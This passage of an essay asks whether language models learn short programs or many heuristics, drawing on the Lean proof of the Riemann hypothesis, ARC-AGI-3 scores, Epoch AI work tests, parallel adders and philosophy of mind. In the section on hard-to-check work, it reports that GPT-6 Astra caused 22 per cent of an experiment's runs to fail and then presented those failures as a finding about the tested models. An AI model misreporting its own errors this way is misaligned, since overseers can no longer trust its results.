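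Lean, which has existed since 2013, reduces the need for mathematicians to recheck the same argument by hand, as the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis within a day (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Dozens of people had compiled the code, two independent tools had confirmed that it proves exactly the Riemann hypothesis as defined in Lean's main library, and several checkers written in different programming languages had accepted every step. Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms. Breitner's checker checked the proof's 1,468,418 definitions and intermediate results in just over three minutes.

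AI has helped solve other open problems too. In early December, djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months, more than between 1992 and 2025. Some were solved by AI alone and others by people with a great deal of help from it. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up only a fifth of AI's results, compared with a quarter of human results in the past decade, even though a computer can test huge numbers of candidates.

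The checked proof establishes that every step of the reasoning is valid, which no test score could. Claude also could not have remembered the answer, because a forgotten proof of the Riemann hypothesis is not a serious possibility. For less famous problems, an existing solution is easier to overlook. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that a website listing the mathematician Paul Erdős's problems changed 111 of them from "open" to "solved" between the start of 2024 and August 2025, and that some already had solutions from years before.

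Claude must have learned many of the techniques from existing mathematics, as any mathematician does. Still, the result is very hard to reconcile with the view that language models mainly retrieve memorised text, or that they can only join fragments of solutions they have seen. A collection of heuristics could explain the result only if the heuristics combine in long, new sequences and something keeps removing the errors.

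### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 uses games without instructions to test whether a model can work out new rules for itself. A player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and a list of possible actions, and has to discover what the cells represent, what the actions do and what the goal is (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*). The score compares the number of actions a model needs with the number needed by people who are new to the game.

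The best model scored 0.51 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026 and 7.78 per cent in July. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported 62.7 per cent for GPT-6 Astra on the standard setup. By November, Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 79 per cent on that setup, according to *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

The standard setup carries forward only the notes the model selects. ARC Prize also tested GPT-6 Astra with a setup that keeps the model's earlier reasoning and condenses it when it gets too long.

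| Reasoning effort | Chosen notes only | Earlier reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The weights were the same in both columns, so much of the model's success depended on building on its own earlier reasoning. A study of single passes through the network would miss this.

ARC Prize observed GPT-6 Astra turning unfamiliar games into "compact symbolic world models". The model wrote a game's mechanics as logical rules and invented its own shorthand to track the state and plan its actions.

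Zeng and colleagues built a system, Schema, that requires a model to work this way. The model writes each game's mechanism as a program, tests the program against everything that has happened so far, and uses it to plan its moves. On the public set of games, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.33 per cent by itself and 95.35 per cent with Schema, without any change to its weights. Schema gave the model a second attempt at games that went badly, but that is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

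A program that predicts a whole game from a few rules is close to what the short-program hypothesis describes, but it is in the text rather than the weights. The network still has to propose the program. It may do so using heuristics about how games usually work, such as "the thing that moves when I press a key is probably me", and then discard the proposals that fail the test.

### Work that is hard to check

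Models do less well when no program can judge the result. The research group Epoch AI tested them on tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and graded the results as it would an employee's. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reported that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 per cent of the requirements on average. The models were better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding, than at open-ended ones. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra let the models it was testing write so little that 22 per cent of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models.

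A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that Claude Fable 5.2 had improved to 82 per cent, but that none of six models met the standard for employees on any task. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas and relied on their first attempts.

Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, tested originality more directly. They asked models to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. The best attempts achieved 15 per cent of the published method's improvement, although the models used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time on experiments. Experiments also let models check their ideas, but they are slower, noisier and more expensive than testing a line of Lean. The models also had to match a single idea that had succeeded and that researchers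 had thought worth publishing, and most people who tried to match it would probably fail too.

These weaknesses fit the idea that a model's first proposal comes from heuristics and that much of its reliability comes from checking. If no check rejects a familiar idea, the model is unlikely to try another. But this is weak evidence about mechanisms, because nobody has an exact algorithm for choosing a research project or designing a clear chart. The cause may instead be that training concentrated on tasks with answers that a computer can mark.

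### The guess behind a valid step

A very short program can find any proof. It lists every possible text in order of length, runs the Lean checker on each one, and stops when it reaches a proof of the statement it was given. Apart from the checker and the library of definitions, it would take less than a page of code. Since the Riemann hypothesis has a proof in Lean, this program would eventually find one. But with an alphabet of 100 symbols there are 10^2,000 texts of only 1,000 characters, and Alpöge's proof has 17 million lines.

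Claude therefore made the search short enough to finish by proposing steps worth checking. Lean accepts or rejects a step regardless of how the network found it, so the finished proof would be equally valid whether the network used an internal algorithm, thousands of weak heuristics favoring a familiar kind of move, or some of each.

A record of the failed attempts would be more informative than the proof. Even a perfect reasoner has to guess which valid steps lead towards the goal, so dead ends aren't evidence of heuristics, but invalid steps could be. If Lean rejected very few steps as invalid even as the proofs grew longer and the mathematics less familiar, the network would probably have a general procedure for drawing correct conclusions. If the rejections rose sharply on unfamiliar material, the correctness of the final proof would depend more on Lean's checking than on the network's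 reasoning.

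## Are a short program and many heuristics really opposites?

An algorithm and thousands of heuristics may not be opposites, because a long list of simple rules can follow from a short one. When researchers concluded that Othello-GPT probably uses a bag of heuristics, one reader raised this possibility and gave the example of a circuit that adds two numbers very fast.

### An adder made of small checks

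Column addition is slow because each column has to wait for the carry from the one before. A fast adder works out all the carries at once. It uses binary numbers, in which every digit is 0 or 1. A column starts a carry if both its digits are 1, and passes on a carry from its right if at least one digit is 1. Counting columns from the right, there is a carry into column 4 if any of these checks succeeds:

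- Column 3 has two 1s.
- Column 2 has two 1s, and column 3 has at least one.
- Column 1 has two 1s, and columns 2 and 3 each have at least one.

In binary, 6 + 3 is 0110 + 0011. Counting from the right, column 2 has two 1s and column 3 has one, so a carry reaches column 4 and the answer is 1001, or 9.

Every column has its own checks, and they can all run at the same time. If logic gates can have any number of inputs, the adder needs only a few layers of gates, however long the numbers are. This would suit a transformer, which also has a fixed number of layers.

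Such a circuit for 64-digit numbers would have 2,080 carry checks and no loop. Switching off one check would look much like removing a heuristic. For example, the check for a carry that starts in column 1 and travels to column 21 matters only if column 1 has two 1s and each of the next 19 columns has exactly one 1, which happens in about one in two million random sums. Ablating part of an exact algorithm can therefore cause errors on only a small family of inputs, so such errors are weaker evidence for heuristics than they seem.

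### One rule for every size

A circuit has a fixed number of inputs, so an adder for four-digit numbers can't add five-digit ones. Computer scientists therefore study families of circuits, with one circuit for each input size. Without further limits, such a family can solve a problem that no program can solve, even if each circuit is trivial. For example, the circuit for size n could ignore its input and always output 1 if the n-th computer program eventually stops, and 0 if it runs forever.

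A family of circuits is uniform if a single program can take any n and print the circuit for that size. This rules out the impossible family but allows the adders. For every pair of columns, the program for the adders writes a check that the right-hand column has two 1s and that every column in between has at least one. A reader of *Deep learning as program synthesis*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that a single circuit is not a general-purpose computer. Uniform families, however, are as powerful as ordinary programs. So in parallel computing, an algorithm is a short description that generates the right circuit for every size.

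The table compares two descriptions of the carry checks, a list of every check's inputs and the program that generates them. The program might take 300 characters, or 2,400 bits, plus a few bits to state the size.

| Binary digits | Carry checks | Bits to list all their inputs | Bits for the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10 | 120 | 2,400 |
| 10 | 55 | 2,200 | 2,400 |
| 64 | 2,080 | 641,000 | 2,400 |
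| 128 | 8,256 | 5,724,000 | 2,400 |

This suggests testing whether a neural network's list of heuristics itself has a short description. If it does, the network may be running an algorithm in parallel. The patterns that make Othello moves legal would pass, since a few nested loops can check for them all. An ordinary processor running those loops would also perform a long series of local checks. Only the order of the checks would hint at a program, and parallel hardware would remove that order by running them all at once.

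The test works only if the range of inputs is large enough. Many experiments on arithmetic use numbers from 0 to about 1,000, which fit in ten binary digits. For an adder of that size, the program is no shorter than the list.

An engineer designing an adder starts with the rule and generates every check from it. Gradient descent trains a network without an explicit rule, and it improves each check only when training examples depend on it. The network's list of checks may therefore have gaps where examples were rare, even if one rule would generate the complete list.

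### Looking for programs among transistors

A correct description of every part of a system can still leave out the program it runs. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied neuroscience methods to a simulation of the MOS 6502, a chip used in early home computers and games consoles. They simulated all 3,510 of its transistors while it started up Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

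Engineers understand this chip completely. It fetches an instruction, decodes it and carries it out, for example by sending two numbers to a unit that adds them. That unit contains one-bit adders, which are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors.

The researchers removed one transistor at a time. In 1,565 cases this had no effect on any game, and in 1,560 it stopped all three. Some of the other transistors were necessary for only one game, but they belong to simple devices such as adders and aren't specific to that game. Labels such as "Donkey Kong transistor" would probably have been different with a different set of games.

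Recording the chip's activity was not much more useful. A few transistors closely tracked the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, although none had a direct role in setting it. A statistical summary of all the activity picked out the chip's clock and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. Both are real parts of the design, but they reveal little about how the chip processes information.

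The neuroscientist David Marr argued that we need to understand a system that processes information at three levels: the problem it solves, the procedure it uses, and the physical parts that carry out the procedure. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, apply these levels to language models. We know the hardware, the matrix multiplications and the training objective, but we can't predict a model's abilities from them. The multiplications are much the same in every transformer, so we can't learn from them what a particular model has learned. *Deep learning as program synthesis* compares a network to a chip that engineers can configure into many different circuits. Every configuration file has the same length, but some of the resulting circuits are much simpler than others.

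Both hypotheses can therefore be true of the same network. One neuron may respond to answers that end in 8 while the network as a whole adds numbers by representing them as points on circles, just as a chip made of transistors can run Donkey Kong.

### Can a mess count against a program?

Supporters of the program synthesis hypothesis defend it by comparing neural networks to the chip. A neuron that takes part in many unrelated tasks looks messy, but so would a transistor that helps keep the score, draw a figure and play a sound. Researchers who find no clean program in a network may therefore be looking at the wrong level.

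This is a reasonable warning, since the methods failed on a chip that certainly runs programs. But a hypothesis has little content if no dissection could count against it. Suppose researchers would find a readable circuit in 40 per cent of networks that had learned a compact program and in 10 per cent of those that had learned only heuristics. By Bayes' rule, finding one would multiply the odds in favour of a program by 4. Finding only a mess would multiply them by 0.6/0.9, or about two-thirds, which is weak evidence against a program. If a mess were equally likely in both cases, a readable circuit would be too, so the circles in modular addition networks would not support the program hypothesis either. The heuristics hypothesis has a similar problem, as one of its defenders has conceded.

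The comparison with the chip also has limits. *Neuroscience Needs Behavior* points out that the researchers already knew that a flow chart could describe the processor's operations. Stanford's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* notes that we don't know whether any such hierarchy can summarise the brain. We don't know this about trained networks either, since nobody designed their internal parts as modules.

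Researchers can also run better experiments on language models. Jonas and Kording thought that removing transistors would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single mathematical operation. Researchers can do this with a language model by giving it thousands of short sums. Failing to find a compact adder in a model that is only adding would be much better evidence against a program than failing to understand a chip that is starting a video game.

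In the discussion of *Deep learning as program synthesis*, a researcher trained in program synthesis wondered what the alternative was. The researcher expected networks to find "a simple-ish solution but not the simplest", with modules like those of living things but also many tangled connections. People on both sides could accept that description and still disagree, mainly about how short the solution is, how much it reuses its parts and how many exceptions it contains.

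### General rules and special cases

English past tenses show how a description can be both a program and a long list. Suppose English has 10,000 verbs, 200 of them irregular. Storing every past tense at 20 bits each takes 200,000 bits. A rule for adding "-ed", with its spelling changes, might take 1,000 bits. Each irregular verb takes another 34 bits, 14 to identify it and 20 for its past tense. The rule and its 200 exceptions then take 7,800 bits, about 4% of the full list.

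The rule handles 98 per cent of the verbs, but the exceptions take up 87 per cent of the description. Whether the system seems to be a compact program or a collection of special cases therefore depends on whether we count verbs or bits.

Solomonoff's ideal predictor would have the same structure on a huge scale, because it would also store many specific facts. New cases are a better test than counting. The rule gives "blicked" for the invented verb "blick", which isn't on the list. A heuristic based on sound might turn "spling" into "splang", because "ring" becomes "rang".

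General procedures and special rules can also compete within a neural network. Suppose a procedure adds 6 points to the right answer's logit, but several heuristics together add 8 points to a familiar wrong answer. If their logits were otherwise equal, the wrong answer would be about seven times as likely as the right one, even though the network had computed the right one. Leela's rejection of winning sacrifices in chess looks like an example. A wrong answer therefore doesn't show that a network lacks an algorithm, because heuristics can outweigh the algorithm's result.

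### How philosophers draw the lines

Beckmann and Queloz make this kind of mixture central to their account of understanding, which they define as grasping how things are connected. Their account has three tiers:

- **Concepts.** One internal feature responds to many descriptions of the same thing. A feature in Claude 3 Sonnet responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures.
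- **Facts.** The model links features to each other, such as the bridge and San Francisco, or keeps track of a changing situation, such as an Othello board.
- **Principles.** A compact circuit replaces many memorised facts, as in modular addition.

Induction heads carry out a short and very general procedure, but they don't reach the top tier because they don't connect facts. A short program is therefore not enough for understanding in this sense. Beckmann and Queloz also stress that memorised fragments and crude heuristics remain alongside the higher tiers. They recommend asking which mechanism handles a particular task, rather than placing the whole model on one tier.

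In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) criticise the inference that a model only predicts tokens, and so can't reason, because developers trained it to predict tokens. They call this the redescription fallacy. Later training rewards other things, and a training objective doesn't describe the mechanism that training produces. They also reject a literal comparison with Blockhead, the philosopher Ned Block's imaginary machine that finds all its replies in a giant database of conversations, because language models memorise some passages but also write text that is not in their training data. Millière and Buckner take more seriously the view that models interpolate, which means that models succeed on inputs similar to their training examples and become unreliable elsewhere.

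Anyone who understands "Jerry loves Paul" can also understand "Paul loves Jerry". In 1988, Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that neural networks either fail to explain this ability or succeed only by implementing a traditional system of symbols and rules. They meant the second possibility as a criticism, but a network that implemented such a system would be good evidence for the short-program hypothesis.

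Millière and Buckner report mixed results from experiments. Standard transformers were nearly perfect at using known words in familiar structures, but almost always failed when a sentence had a deeper structure than any in training. Later researchers blamed part of this failure on accidental patterns in the test's format, and transformers did much better without those patterns. In another experiment, models trained only on sentences in which the subject and verb were adjacent still made them agree when many words separated them. A heuristic that matched the verb to the nearest noun would have worked in training but failed on this test.

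Failures can be ambiguous as well. Keller and Eisenmann describe a test in which someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", and the model must infer what that person believes is inside. GPT-3.5, a model from 2022, passed the original test but failed when the bag was transparent, so it seemed to be repeating a familiar answer. But later researchers removed many of the errors by spelling out consequences of the change, such as the person being able to see through the bag, so part of the problem was that models had not inferred them.

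Keller and Eisenmann rightly argue that a simple training objective doesn't show that models merely memorise patterns. But a model that does more than memorise needn't have learned a short program.

### Four things to measure

Researchers can make the contrast more precise by measuring it separately for each task.

| Measurement | Expected from a short program | Expected from many heuristics |
|---|---|---|
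| Reuse across tasks | The same parts compute the same result in many tasks | Most tasks have their own parts |
| Errors on rare inputs | About as common as on frequent inputs that need the same steps | More common as inputs become rarer |
| Description of the circuit | A short rule with few exceptions | Not much shorter than a full list |
| Wider range of inputs | The rule hardly grows | The number of distinct rules keeps growing |

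Two tasks can share neurons by chance. If each depends on a random 1 per cent of a model's neurons, the shared neurons will make up about 0.5 per cent of the two sets combined. For sums written in digits and in English words, the figure was 14.5 per cent. But some of those shared neurons might only favour numbers as answers. Copying an intermediate result from one task into another gives stronger evidence of reuse, and researchers did this when they moved a sum from plain arithmetic into a question about months. Little reuse doesn't rule out a short program, though, since the parallel adder has a separate check for every pair of columns.

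To study errors on rare inputs, researchers should compare rare and common cases that need the same steps, as the cipher tests did. They can then look for the cause of an error with a method that Millière and Buckner describe. Suppose a model writes a plural verb after a singular subject. A probe can show whether the model's internal activity wrongly represents the subject as plural. If it does, and changing that representation to singular corrects the verb, the procedure for agreement was probably working but had received the wrong input. If the model represented the subject as singular, the fault lies in the procedure or in heuristics that outweighed it.

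To measure a circuit's description length, researchers can replace its neurons with the predictions of a short rule and see how much accuracy the model keeps. Adding the length of the rule, the length of its exceptions and the extra loss gives only an upper limit on the description length. Supporters of the program hypothesis could still make their claim testable by naming a figure in advance, such as a rule of 10,000 bits that preserves 95 per cent of a model's accuracy on sums. *Deep learning as program synthesis* favours the learning coefficient, a measure of flatness from singular learning theory that doesn't require a readable circuit.

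Predictions conflict about how a network's size affects what it learns. The researchers who studied Othello-GPT suggested that a smaller network might have to learn a real algorithm because it would have less room for separate rules. One of their readers thought a larger network might have more integrated heuristics that depend on one another. A better test than counting neurons would be to compare models that add numbers below 100 with models that add numbers below 1,000. A model that adds on circles would need only one more circle, with a period of 1,000, while a model with separate rules for narrow ranges of answers would need about ten times as many rules. Neuron counts can't settle the question because weight decay can favour many copies of the same mechanism.
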